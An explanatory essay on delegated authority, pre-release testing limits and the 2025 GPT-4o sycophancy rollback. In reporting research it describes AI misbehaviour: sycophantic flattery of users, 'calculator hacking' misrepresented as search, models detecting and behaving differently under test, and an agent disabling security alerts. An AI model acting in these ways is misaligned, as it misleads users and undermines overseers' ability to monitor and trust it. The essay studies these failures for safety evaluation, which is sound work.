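# Why deployed AI systems are pushed past their tested limits, and how the boundary of trust is discovered in practice

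## Tested limits, delegated authority and trust

Developers test an AI system before release, on tasks and under conditions they choose. People who find the system useful then tend to give it other tasks, wider permissions and less supervision, until they depend on it in circumstances that no test covered. How far this can safely go and how organisations find out are questions for AI safety, though much of the vocabulary comes from older research on how people use automated machinery.

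A hypothetical online shoe shop buys an assistant that runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. The assistant reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and drafts a refund, which an employee approves or rejects. Before putting the assistant into use, the shop tests it on 1,000 old complaints, all in English and about orders under $200. Five of the drafts would have refunded money the shop did not owe. Six months later, the staff are approving nearly every draft unchanged, and the manager lets the assistant pay refunds itself.

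The assistant is an *agent*, an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, sending messages or changing files. The button is an *approval prompt*, a request that a person allow or refuse the agent's next action. The assistant's *tested limits* are the tasks, conditions and scale of use that its evaluation before release covered. The shop's trial set these at a thousand drafts in English, for amounts under $200. The assistant's *delegated authority* covers the actions it may take without a person approving each one. For six months a person had to approve every payment, and after that the assistant could make any payment without approval.

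Mittal, Neville and colleagues point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) that people delegate in short, loose instructions. The agent therefore gets some discretion over how to do the work and how to report on it. If the manager tells the assistant to refund "fair" complaints, the assistant decides what is fair.

*Trust* is what the manager believes about the assistant. *Reliance* is acting on its output or letting it act, whatever she believes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI, separates the two, partly because a person may have to rely on a system that she does not much trust. An employee with 300 drafts to clear before closing time is in roughly that position. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) point out that reliance on automation comes in degrees. They also argue that trust still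 guides reliance where a machine is too complex, or its situation too unpredictable, for people to understand it fully.

The *boundary of trust* is the point beyond which giving a system more authority in a given setting would, on average, do more harm than good. It depends on the consequences of giving that authority rather than on the manager's confidence, so a manager can trust a system far too much or far too little.

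### Five ways authority widens

| What widens | In the shoe shop | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | The assistant starts handling warranty claims | The use |
| Permissions | It gets access to the payment system | The system |
| Freedom from checking | The shop removes the button, or staff stop reading before they press it | The system in the first case, the use in the second |
| Number of users | The shop opens in three more countries | The use |
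| Stakes per action | Schools begin to place $5,000 orders | The use |

A new permission changes the system because an agent is more than its model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software that contains one or more models and acts in an environment, so adding a payment tool makes an agent a different piece of software. A change in how people check the agent's work is harder to classify. If the shop removes the approval prompt, it has edited the system, and there is probably a record of the edit. But if the staff keep approving drafts without reading them, the software and the official rules stay the same. Although the assistant has no more formal authority than before, in practice its payments go through without review.

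New tasks, more users and higher stakes can all arrive without any change to the software, so a company that repeats its tests only when it installs a new version will miss them. Growth in the number of users matters more than it seems to because it exposes *rare failures*, which are too infrequent to appear reliably in a test set but likely to occur at the scale of real use. Suppose the assistant badly mishandles one complaint in 20,000. A trial on 1,000 complaints has about a 5% chance of showing this failure, but a shop that handles 2,000 complaints a day will see it about once every ten days.

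The manager's decision combined two of the five, a new permission and less checking, which several recent frameworks are designed to separate. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses one five-step scale for what a system can affect and another for how much it acts without a person. A pending draft that staff can still amend is one step below a payment, which is hard to undo, on the first scale. The second scale places an agent that pauses for sign-off one step below an agent that people only watch. The shop moved up both scales at once. It could have moved up only one, for instance by letting the assistant make the payment only after an employee approved it.

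*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates permission to take part in an action from how independently the action proceeds, and allows limits on value even for an agent that can only make proposals. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses the level of autonomy to represent the accountability an organisation is willing to assume. At the middle of its five levels, an action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some way to limit the damage.

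The frameworks disagree on whether the two scales are independent. Feng and colleagues treat them as separate. For example, an agent that can only call a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with many tools may stop to ask at every turn. Safin and Balta reply that in regulated work the choice of one constrains the other, since an agent that acts alone has nobody to correct its errors and so needs a narrower reach. Both can be right, because Feng and colleagues describe what a designer can build, while Safin and Balta describe what an organisation should run. Safin and Balta draw the trade-off as a set of curves, but these are a sketch and not based on measurements.

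### What evaluation before release consists of

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a ChatGPT update, lists the checks that new versions went through at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by over 100 experts, describes much the same methods as common practice.

Developers test models largely on fixed sets of problems, in mathematics, coding or conversation, and score the answers. Because the problems stay the same, developers can compare the scores of different versions. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful a model will be to its users.

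Experts at OpenAI also talk to the model to look for faults that the scores miss. Staff call these sessions "vibe checks", and the sessions depend on the judgement of people who know how the model should behave.

In *red-teaming*, people or automated systems act as attackers and look for inputs that get past the model's safeguards. Unlike a fixed test set, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. Its results also vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they run and what tools the model has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low. At OpenAI in 2025, the safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block a release.

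The last of the four is an *A/B test*, a trial on a small share of real users. Some users get the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the company compares their ratings, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use. This is the only one of the four in which the people using the model are not there to test it, and the company sees mainly aggregate data about them.

Many developers then use a *staged release*, giving the system to more users, places or tasks in steps, with a check before each step. If a step goes badly, they can use *rollback*, a return to an earlier version or state. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) that OpenAI's September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users within days. That schedule leaves time to catch obvious failures but little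 time to catch those that develop slowly.

The tests for Astra were larger than the 2025 list suggests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company ran the model in simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour (conduct that goes against what developers or users intended). This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, but the ratio does not show how often Astra goes wrong per task, which someone deciding what an agent may do unsupervised would also want to know.

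None of these tests involves the shoe shop. The developer doesn't know its refund policy, customers or payment system, so the thousand old complaints are the only evidence of how this assistant performs in this job. Even thorough testing leaves much unknown, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that tests before deployment are, alone, a poor guide to how agents behave once they are running.

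### Why the boundary belongs to a setting

Some arithmetic shows how little of the boundary depends on the model. Say that it costs the shop *k* = $1 in staff time to check a refund, that the assistant wrongly pays out a proportion *p* = 0.5% of the time, and that a checker catches a proportion *d* = 80% of those mistakes. Let *r* be the share of a wrong payment that the shop can later recover, for now zero. Checking a refund of value *V* then saves, on average, *p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *V*. It pays for itself when that is more than *k*, which is to say when

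*V* > *k* / (*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*)) = $1 / (0.005 × 0.8) = $250.

So the shop should let the assistant pay refunds below $250 and have a person check the larger ones. This boundary can change even if the assistant doesn't. If the shop can recover 90% of any wrong payment, the boundary rises to $2,500. If instead the checkers are tired and catch only one mistake in five, it rises to $1,000 because such checking is hardly worth paying for, though it may be more sensible to get better checkers.

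The least certain number in the formula is *p*. Five errors in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.16% to 1.16%, which puts the boundary between $110 and $770. The trial also covered only orders under $200, so the $250 figure assumes that the assistant does as well on larger orders. The formula also uses averages, but errors can come in clusters. If a customer finds a wording that always produces a refund and posts it online, *p* can jump within an afternoon.

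*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), lists features of a task that include how severe a failure would be, how easily somebody can verify the result and how far the task's effects can be undone. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, is irreversible. Safin and Balta add that reversibility depends on the action and not on who authorises it, so a manager's signature does not make a payment any easier to get back. *Recoverability* is the broader term, covering whether people can undo the effects of a failure and how much time, effort and money that takes.

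Test results also depend on the setting. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and warns that testing a bare model gives a misleading picture of one that will work as an agent. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) adds that most safety tests look at isolated prompts and answers, while safety in practice depends on who is using the system and for what. The model may also get credit for other people's work. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that good or bad outcomes may come from the workflow, from incentives or from how staff and the system interact. The shoe shop's six quiet months might owe a lot to one employee who recognises the customers that complain every week. If so, the record partly reflects her work, and it stops being a guide once the manager takes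 her out of the process.

Engineers in other industries already write their claims this way, in safety cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a *safety case* as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe to operate in a particular context". If the context changes, someone has to make the argument again.

### Too much authority and too little

A shop can trust a system too much or too little. Research on automation has long called the corresponding mistakes by individual users *misuse*, which is relying on a machine too much, and *disuse*, which is neglecting one that would have helped. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces both terms to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, *Humans and Automation*. For advice, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting a wrong recommendation and under-reliance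 as rejecting a right one. Correcting one without causing the other seems to be hard. In their review, seven studies found that interventions meant to improve people's reliance helped, five found that they did harm, and six found no clear effect.

Too little authority can be the more expensive mistake. Suppose the shoe shop is cautious and checks every refund above $50. On a $100 refund it spends $1 to save 40 cents, and with 1,000 of those a day it wastes $600. Suppose instead it is reckless and checks nothing below $1,000. On a refund just under that limit it saves $1 but loses $4, so if only 20 a day are that large, its net loss on them is $60. The cautious shop will have no incident to explain, so nobody will ask it to account for the $600. The reckless shop also risks that afternoon when a trick spreads among its customers. The averages leave out this risk, which may be reason enough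 for a lower limit.

Mittal and colleagues sorted 6,623 reports of agent failures from Reddit and found 276 in which an agent took a consequential step without asking and 81 in which it asked when it should have carried on. These counts do not show how common each failure is, since people post about what annoys or alarms them, and the paper finds no relation between how often a failure is reported on Reddit and how many users have met it. The paper also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the failures they considered most severe as the hardest to notice. If they are right, an organisation may go past its boundary without noticing for some time.

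In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of agents and found them more willing to delegate communication and travel than matters of physical or mental health. The researchers conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person stays involved or keeps the final say. The written answers, which came only from people open to some AI involvement, support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. In those answers, 66% asked for help alongside their own work and 48% wanted the AI to do the job itself, while under 9% explicitly kept the right to approve or make the final decision.

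## Why testing before release cannot cover real use

Tests before release miss failures for four reasons. Developers run too few tests to see rare failures, and the inputs they test differ from the ones users send. An agent's tools and surroundings also combine in more ways than anyone could list. Finally, people change what they do once a system is available. Running more tests helps a great deal with rare failures but hardly at all with people's changing habits.

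### Too few tests for rare failures

Suppose the shoe shop's trial had gone perfectly, with no wrong refunds in 1,000 complaints. The manager still could not conclude that the assistant never makes mistakes, but she could work out how common they might be. Say that the assistant fails on each complaint with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* complaints without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still give a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

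(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. For 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. If users then make a million requests a day, that test record is compatible with up to 3,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 tests are too few to show which. The same arithmetic applies to the miles a self-driving car covers without a crash.

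| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Failures at that rate, with a million uses a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 100 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 1 in about three years |

A developer moves down this table quite slowly, even with large test sets. OpenAI ran 54,000 simulated tasks for GPT-6 Astra, and a kind of misbehaviour that never appeared in them could still occur once in 18,000 tasks. The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. If someone made 1,000 prompts by rewording 100 prompts ten times each, the real bound may be closer to 3% than 0.3%.

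Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. Such systems were usually required to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ over a mission of one to ten hours. A program that fails on each input with probability *p* will fail at least once in *n* inputs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The two NASA researchers started from the required failure probability and used this formula to find the largest acceptable *p*. A flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours. To keep the chance of any failure in that time down to 10⁻⁹, *p* can be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

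To measure a failure rate directly, testers have to wait for failures. A program with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in ten hours runs for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Running ten copies at once cuts the expected wait to 114,155 years, and running 10,000 cuts it to 114 years. Even then, the testers would have seen only one failure, too few for a confident estimate.

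### Why fixing bugs does not rescue the method

When a test reveals a failure, programmers fix the cause and continue testing, and the program gets better. *Reliability growth models* plot this improvement and extend the line to predict when the program will reach the required reliability.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program still failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug, but on fewer than one in 1,000 after they removed six. A straight line through the logarithms of these failure rates would reach the aircraft standard after 23 bugs were removed. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures also assume, without evidence,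 that the line stays straight for another eleven orders of magnitude below the data.

The slowdown seems to be general. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that testers tend to first find the faults that cause frequent failures, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In one command and control system, about twelve times as much testing increased the average running time between failures less than fourfold. In records he cites from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

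A fix can introduce a new fault. For safety-critical software, Littlewood takes the cautious approach of treating the repaired program as a new one and counting its failure-free tests from zero. This is difficult for AI developers, who change their models often. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, add that developers cannot correct a probabilistic system's errors one by one, as they might in ordinary software. Starting from zero is probably too strict when two versions of a model have a lot in common, but nobody has a good way to determine how much of the old test record still applies.

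Another possible way around this problem is redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, a majority vote among them fails on about three in a trillion. Butler and Finelli reject the independence assumption. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than independent programs would. Littlewood explains this partly by the fact that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Redundancy still helps, but it is difficult to measure how much. A company that uses one language model to check another's work faces the same difficulty, which may be worse if the two were trained on similar text.

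Butler and Finelli call a failure rate above 10⁻³ per hour low reliability, one between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ moderate, and one below 10⁻⁷ ultrareliable. Testing can establish low reliability and, with effort, some of the moderate range. Littlewood's example of a serious effort is the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its testers ran roughly 46,000 demands, enough in principle to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with 99% confidence.

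Testing a chatbot is easier than testing an aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and much faster than in real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to handle it could meet even the 10⁻⁹ standard after about 16 months of testing. They add that someone also has to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Another model often does this checking for language models, and if it overlooks some failures, the test can appear to show that there were none.

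### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

The rule of three uses only the fact that each test passed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same tests, and its method is the best reply to Butler and Finelli so far. A language model's output is partly random, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on the 500th attempt. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that a reply to it will show a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison. Two queries can both pass a test when one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000,000 and the other 1 in 50, so recording only pass or fail discards the warning that the second query provides.

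Researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many replies to the same query. It is cheaper to choose a specific harmful reply and calculate how likely the model is to produce it, which is what Jones and colleagues did in most of their experiments. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one bad reply is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

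When all the probabilities are equal, this is Butler and Finelli's formula. In practice they are very unequal, and a few queries often account for most of the risk. The forecast therefore focuses on how the largest value grows with the number of queries.

The researchers convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and keep the ten highest scores in the test set. In a set of 1,000 queries, the highest score represents a one-in-1,000 query and the tenth highest a one-in-100 query. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect these scores to fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The researchers fit that line and extend it to estimate the score of the worst query in 10,000 or 90,000.

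Jones and colleagues tested whether a small sample of queries could forecast the worst result in a much larger set. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A developer who gets an underestimate may release a model that should have stayed in testing.

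A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the developer could not have learned anything this specific from the rule of three. Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolation is also weaker here, because they were objecting to a leap of eleven orders of magnitude that nobody could check. Jones and colleagues extrapolate by only two or three orders of magnitude and compare the result with real outputs. They think the method would extend to billions of queries, although checking that would be too expensive.

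The forecast has two requirements that a developer may not be able to meet. Someone has to name the behaviour in advance, because an elicitation probability is the probability of a specific behaviour. The test queries must also come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues assume this throughout and say they did not study what happens when it is false.

### Real inputs and test inputs

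Test cases often don't represent the cases a system meets in real use. The Sizewell tests ran to tens of thousands of demands, but these were not statistically representative of the demands the reactor would make, so they could not directly support a reliability figure. Littlewood reports that the experts had wanted to claim one failure in 10,000 and settled for one in 1,000. The shoe shop tested 1,000 complaints in English and none in German, so when it opens in Germany, *n* for German complaints is zero and the rule of three gives no bound.

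Inputs can also change while the users stay the same. Several hospitals have used machine learning to predict sepsis, a dangerous condition that doctors find hard to spot early. According to Kroll and Berzins, these tools won praise at first, but some then worked less well in a second hospital, and others got worse over time within a single hospital. The suspected causes include differences in how staff make and record decisions, which an evaluation of the tool's accuracy would not detect.

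For language models the mismatch is partly deliberate. Developers choose prompts that are difficult or have caused trouble before, which is an efficient way to find faults but a poor way to learn how often they will occur. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested an alternative at OpenAI. They took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the old model's last reply and had the unreleased model write a new one. An automated grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies served as a forecast. After release, the researchers applied the same grading to real traffic to check the forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

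The replay was much better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for which both methods made a prediction, the replay got the direction right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, barely better than chance. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the typical error as a factor of 1.5.

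The researchers had predicted that the replay would beat the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. Overall it did not. GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor, which made the simple assumption hard to beat. In the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replay was closer in 8. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

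Williams and colleagues traced most of their large forecasting errors to differences between the simulated software and the live system. Changes in what users asked mattered less, since with a perfect copy of the live system the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, gave usable forecasts, with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An established chat service can therefore reduce much of the mismatch between test and real inputs by replaying past conversations, but a shop launching a new kind of agent has none to replay.

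Replay does not remove the problem of rare failures either. OpenAI says replay cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A service that handles a million messages a day could have five such failures daily that the forecast would not reliably predict.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested and may then behave differently, so test results can make them look either safer or more dangerous than they are in real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each kind of traditional test, but only about 5% of real conversations and of replayed ones. Because the direction of the distortion is hard to guess, a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a few points from every score. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*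 (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen examined whether six models respected warnings. All six did worse in the test than in roughly comparable real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Attempts succeeded 61% of the time when the model correctly guessed the test's purpose, but 23% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, in which case ignoring a warning might look like the right answer.

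### Combinations of tools and surroundings

Kroll and Berzins call a system's world *closed* if designers can bound the situations the system will meet, and *open* if they cannot. A program that decides whether a face belongs to one of 200 employees works in a nearly closed world. An agent with access to email, files and a payment system works in an open one. With 20 tools, it could make about ten trillion different sequences of ten calls, not counting differences in what the tools return.

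The number of possible sequences overstates the difficulty of testing, because most are harmless and many are similar, so testers can learn a good deal from a sample. The harder cases combine two things that are safe separately but unsafe together. Infobae recounts a case at OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from a monitoring system and switched off security alerts. Testers might check separately that an agent follows such instructions and that it leaves monitoring alone, but it takes some imagination to test a case where following the instruction seems to require interfering with the monitoring.

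Good behaviour in short tests is weak evidence about long tasks. Williams and colleagues note that a single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, each of which may depend on the results of earlier ones or change something outside the conversation. By Butler and Finelli's formula, an agent with a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious mistake at each step has about a 5% chance of making at least one in 500 steps. This figure is only a rough guide, because one mistake can lead to another and so the steps are not really independent.

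Testers also struggle to make the test environment realistic. They can seldom rebuild every file, account and network service as it was at the time of the original task, and they cannot run an unreleased agent on the live systems because the test could then cause the damage it was supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. A judge model that saw a real and a simulated continuation at first picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell the two apart. The rate rose to 49.5% when they gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

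This impressive result removes much of the objection for coding agents inside OpenAI. But the company had the records and chose tasks for which it had the complete state of the code. A developer selling an agent to thousands of businesses does not have a copy of each customer's systems.

Developers sometimes learn what to test for only when people use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its own staff a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests to catch those failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before it restored limited access.

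### People who adapt

A test set that accurately samples what people do today can be out of date a month after release, because the release gives them reasons to act differently. Customers learn which complaints get quick refunds, and attackers study the defences they meet. Staff check the agent's work less and give it new tasks, as in the shoe shop. Better sampling before release cannot capture this behaviour because it does not exist yet.

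This complicates even a fair comparison, as the sepsis tools show. A hospital may treat the tool as an aid and leave the decision to the doctor. The tool's safety then seems to depend on the doctor's judgement, but Kroll and Berzins point out that the tool changes that judgement. Evidence about doctors working alone and tests of the tool alone are therefore both poor guides to how well doctors will do with the tool.

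Williams and colleagues have some of the most direct evidence that conditions change after release. They tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour and found that, for the typical category, the rates varied more while a single model was in use than they did from one model to the next. OpenAI also updated the instructions it gives the model, which may explain some of this variation. Still, in many categories, a rate measured before release would have become outdated even without a new model.

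One weakness of replay is that it keeps the user's messages fixed, even though they were written to an older model. Early attempts to simulate further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, which suggests that this weakness was small for these chat models. But the models were closely related, and Williams and colleagues warn that the forecasts may not hold if a model's capabilities change suddenly. An A/B test includes people who can react to the new version, and OpenAI used this kind of test in 2025 before releasing a ChatGPT update that it later withdrew. However, an A/B test can only catch changes that happen while it is running.

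### Formal proof

If testing cannot cover every case, a developer might try to prove that the software is correct. A *formal proof* shows by logic that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Ruling out a failure that would occur once in a billion uses is then no harder than ruling out one that would occur once in a thousand, because the proof does not depend on testing each case.

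Littlewood raised three objections to relying on proofs that a program meets its specification. Proofs can contain errors, the methods of the time could handle only fairly small programs, and the specification may not capture what the engineers actually need. Computers can now check much longer proofs than they could in 2000, which weakens the first two objections but not the third. Kroll and Berzins make the same distinction in the usual engineering terms. *Verification* compares a system with its specification, and *validation* checks whether the specification reflects what people want.

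In the shoe shop, a programmer could prove that the payment software never makes a refund larger than the price of the order, whatever a customer or the language model writes. But five refunds of $90 on the same $90 order would each satisfy this rule. The programmer could prevent this by limiting the total refund for each order, but would then depend on the order record being right. The manager cares most about whether the shop owes the customer a refund, and this has no formal definition to prove anything against. Kroll and Berzins note that this is normal in machine learning, where developers specify the desired behaviour mainly through the examples they choose.

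Proof is more useful for a simple safeguard around a complicated system. Sizewell B had a main protection system with 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup. Littlewood imagines a similar arrangement in which the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and a proof leaves engineers 99% sure that the backup is perfect. If a flaw in the backup is independent of failures in the main system, the chance that both fail on the same demand is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or one in a million. Direct testing would need about three million demands without a failure to support that figure. The independence assumption could be wrong, though Littlewood finds it easier to believe than the claim that two complicated programs fail independently.

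The shop could similarly test the assistant and prove that a limit on total refunds holds. The limit would prevent an enormous payment to one customer, but the assistant could still refund thousands of ordinary orders that were never faulty.

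## The ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it within days. The update had done well in fixed tests and in a trial with real users. Its fault was *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. People noticed within a weekend, so this was not a rare failure that a larger test set would have caught.

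### What changed in training

OpenAI builds an update from many small changes to training, which staff test separately and then combine in one model. Part of the training is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The model's resulting behavior depends on how much weight each signal has.

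For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased sycophancy further because they can favour agreeable answers.

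An invented example shows how this can happen. A user describes a bad business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the frank reply leads by

0.2 × (1 − *w*) − 0.4 × *w* = 0.2 − 0.6*w*.

The frank reply therefore scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. Suppose two changes to training each shift 0.2 of the weight towards approval. With either change alone, the frank reply still leads by 0.08. With both, the flattering reply leads by 0.04, so training starts to favour it. Someone who tested each change separately would not have found this problem.

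### What each check could detect

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety.

Those scores came from the fixed test sets, which OpenAI calls offline evaluations. The tests could detect a decline in coding ability, for example, and some covered personality, but none measured sycophancy. A model's score therefore didn't fall if it became more sycophantic. Fixed tests can measure sycophancy when someone decides to test for it, as OpenAI showed a few months later.

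The safety tests aimed at malicious users didn't catch the flattery, because someone who wants to hear that his plan is brilliant isn't attacking the system, and praising the plan breaks no rule about dangerous content. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. These tests might have caught some of the worst replies, but probably only if the test messages came from people who had already made a bad decision and wanted approval for it.

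The trial on a small share of users gave the most encouraging result. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. A trial like this can detect a version that annoys people or drives them away, but it cannot easily distinguish an answer that helps from one that merely pleases, since both can earn a thumbs-up. It was also a poor check on this update because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have made approval a better guide to whether the answers were good.

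Later research suggests that flattery is common across models. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study of 11 models, published in *Science* in March 2026. When people described personal dilemmas, the models took their side 49% more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right. This suggests that user ratings are least reliable when users are wrong, because they are unlikely to mark down a reply that agrees with them.

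It is less clear why people in the trial liked a model that others mocked as soon as it came out. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Praise that is pleasant once may be irritating by the twentieth answer. Or the trial may have accurately reflected the average user's opinion, since the complaints came from the most vocal users.

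Only the hands-on testing produced a warning. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this account is right, the team had identified the fault before release. But a few testers cannot easily show how often a fault occurs, and OpenAI had no rule for when testers' concerns should stop a launch.

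No release test measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so the omission is hard to excuse on technical grounds.

### The decision to release

OpenAI says it had to weigh good test results against the subjective doubts of a few experts. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

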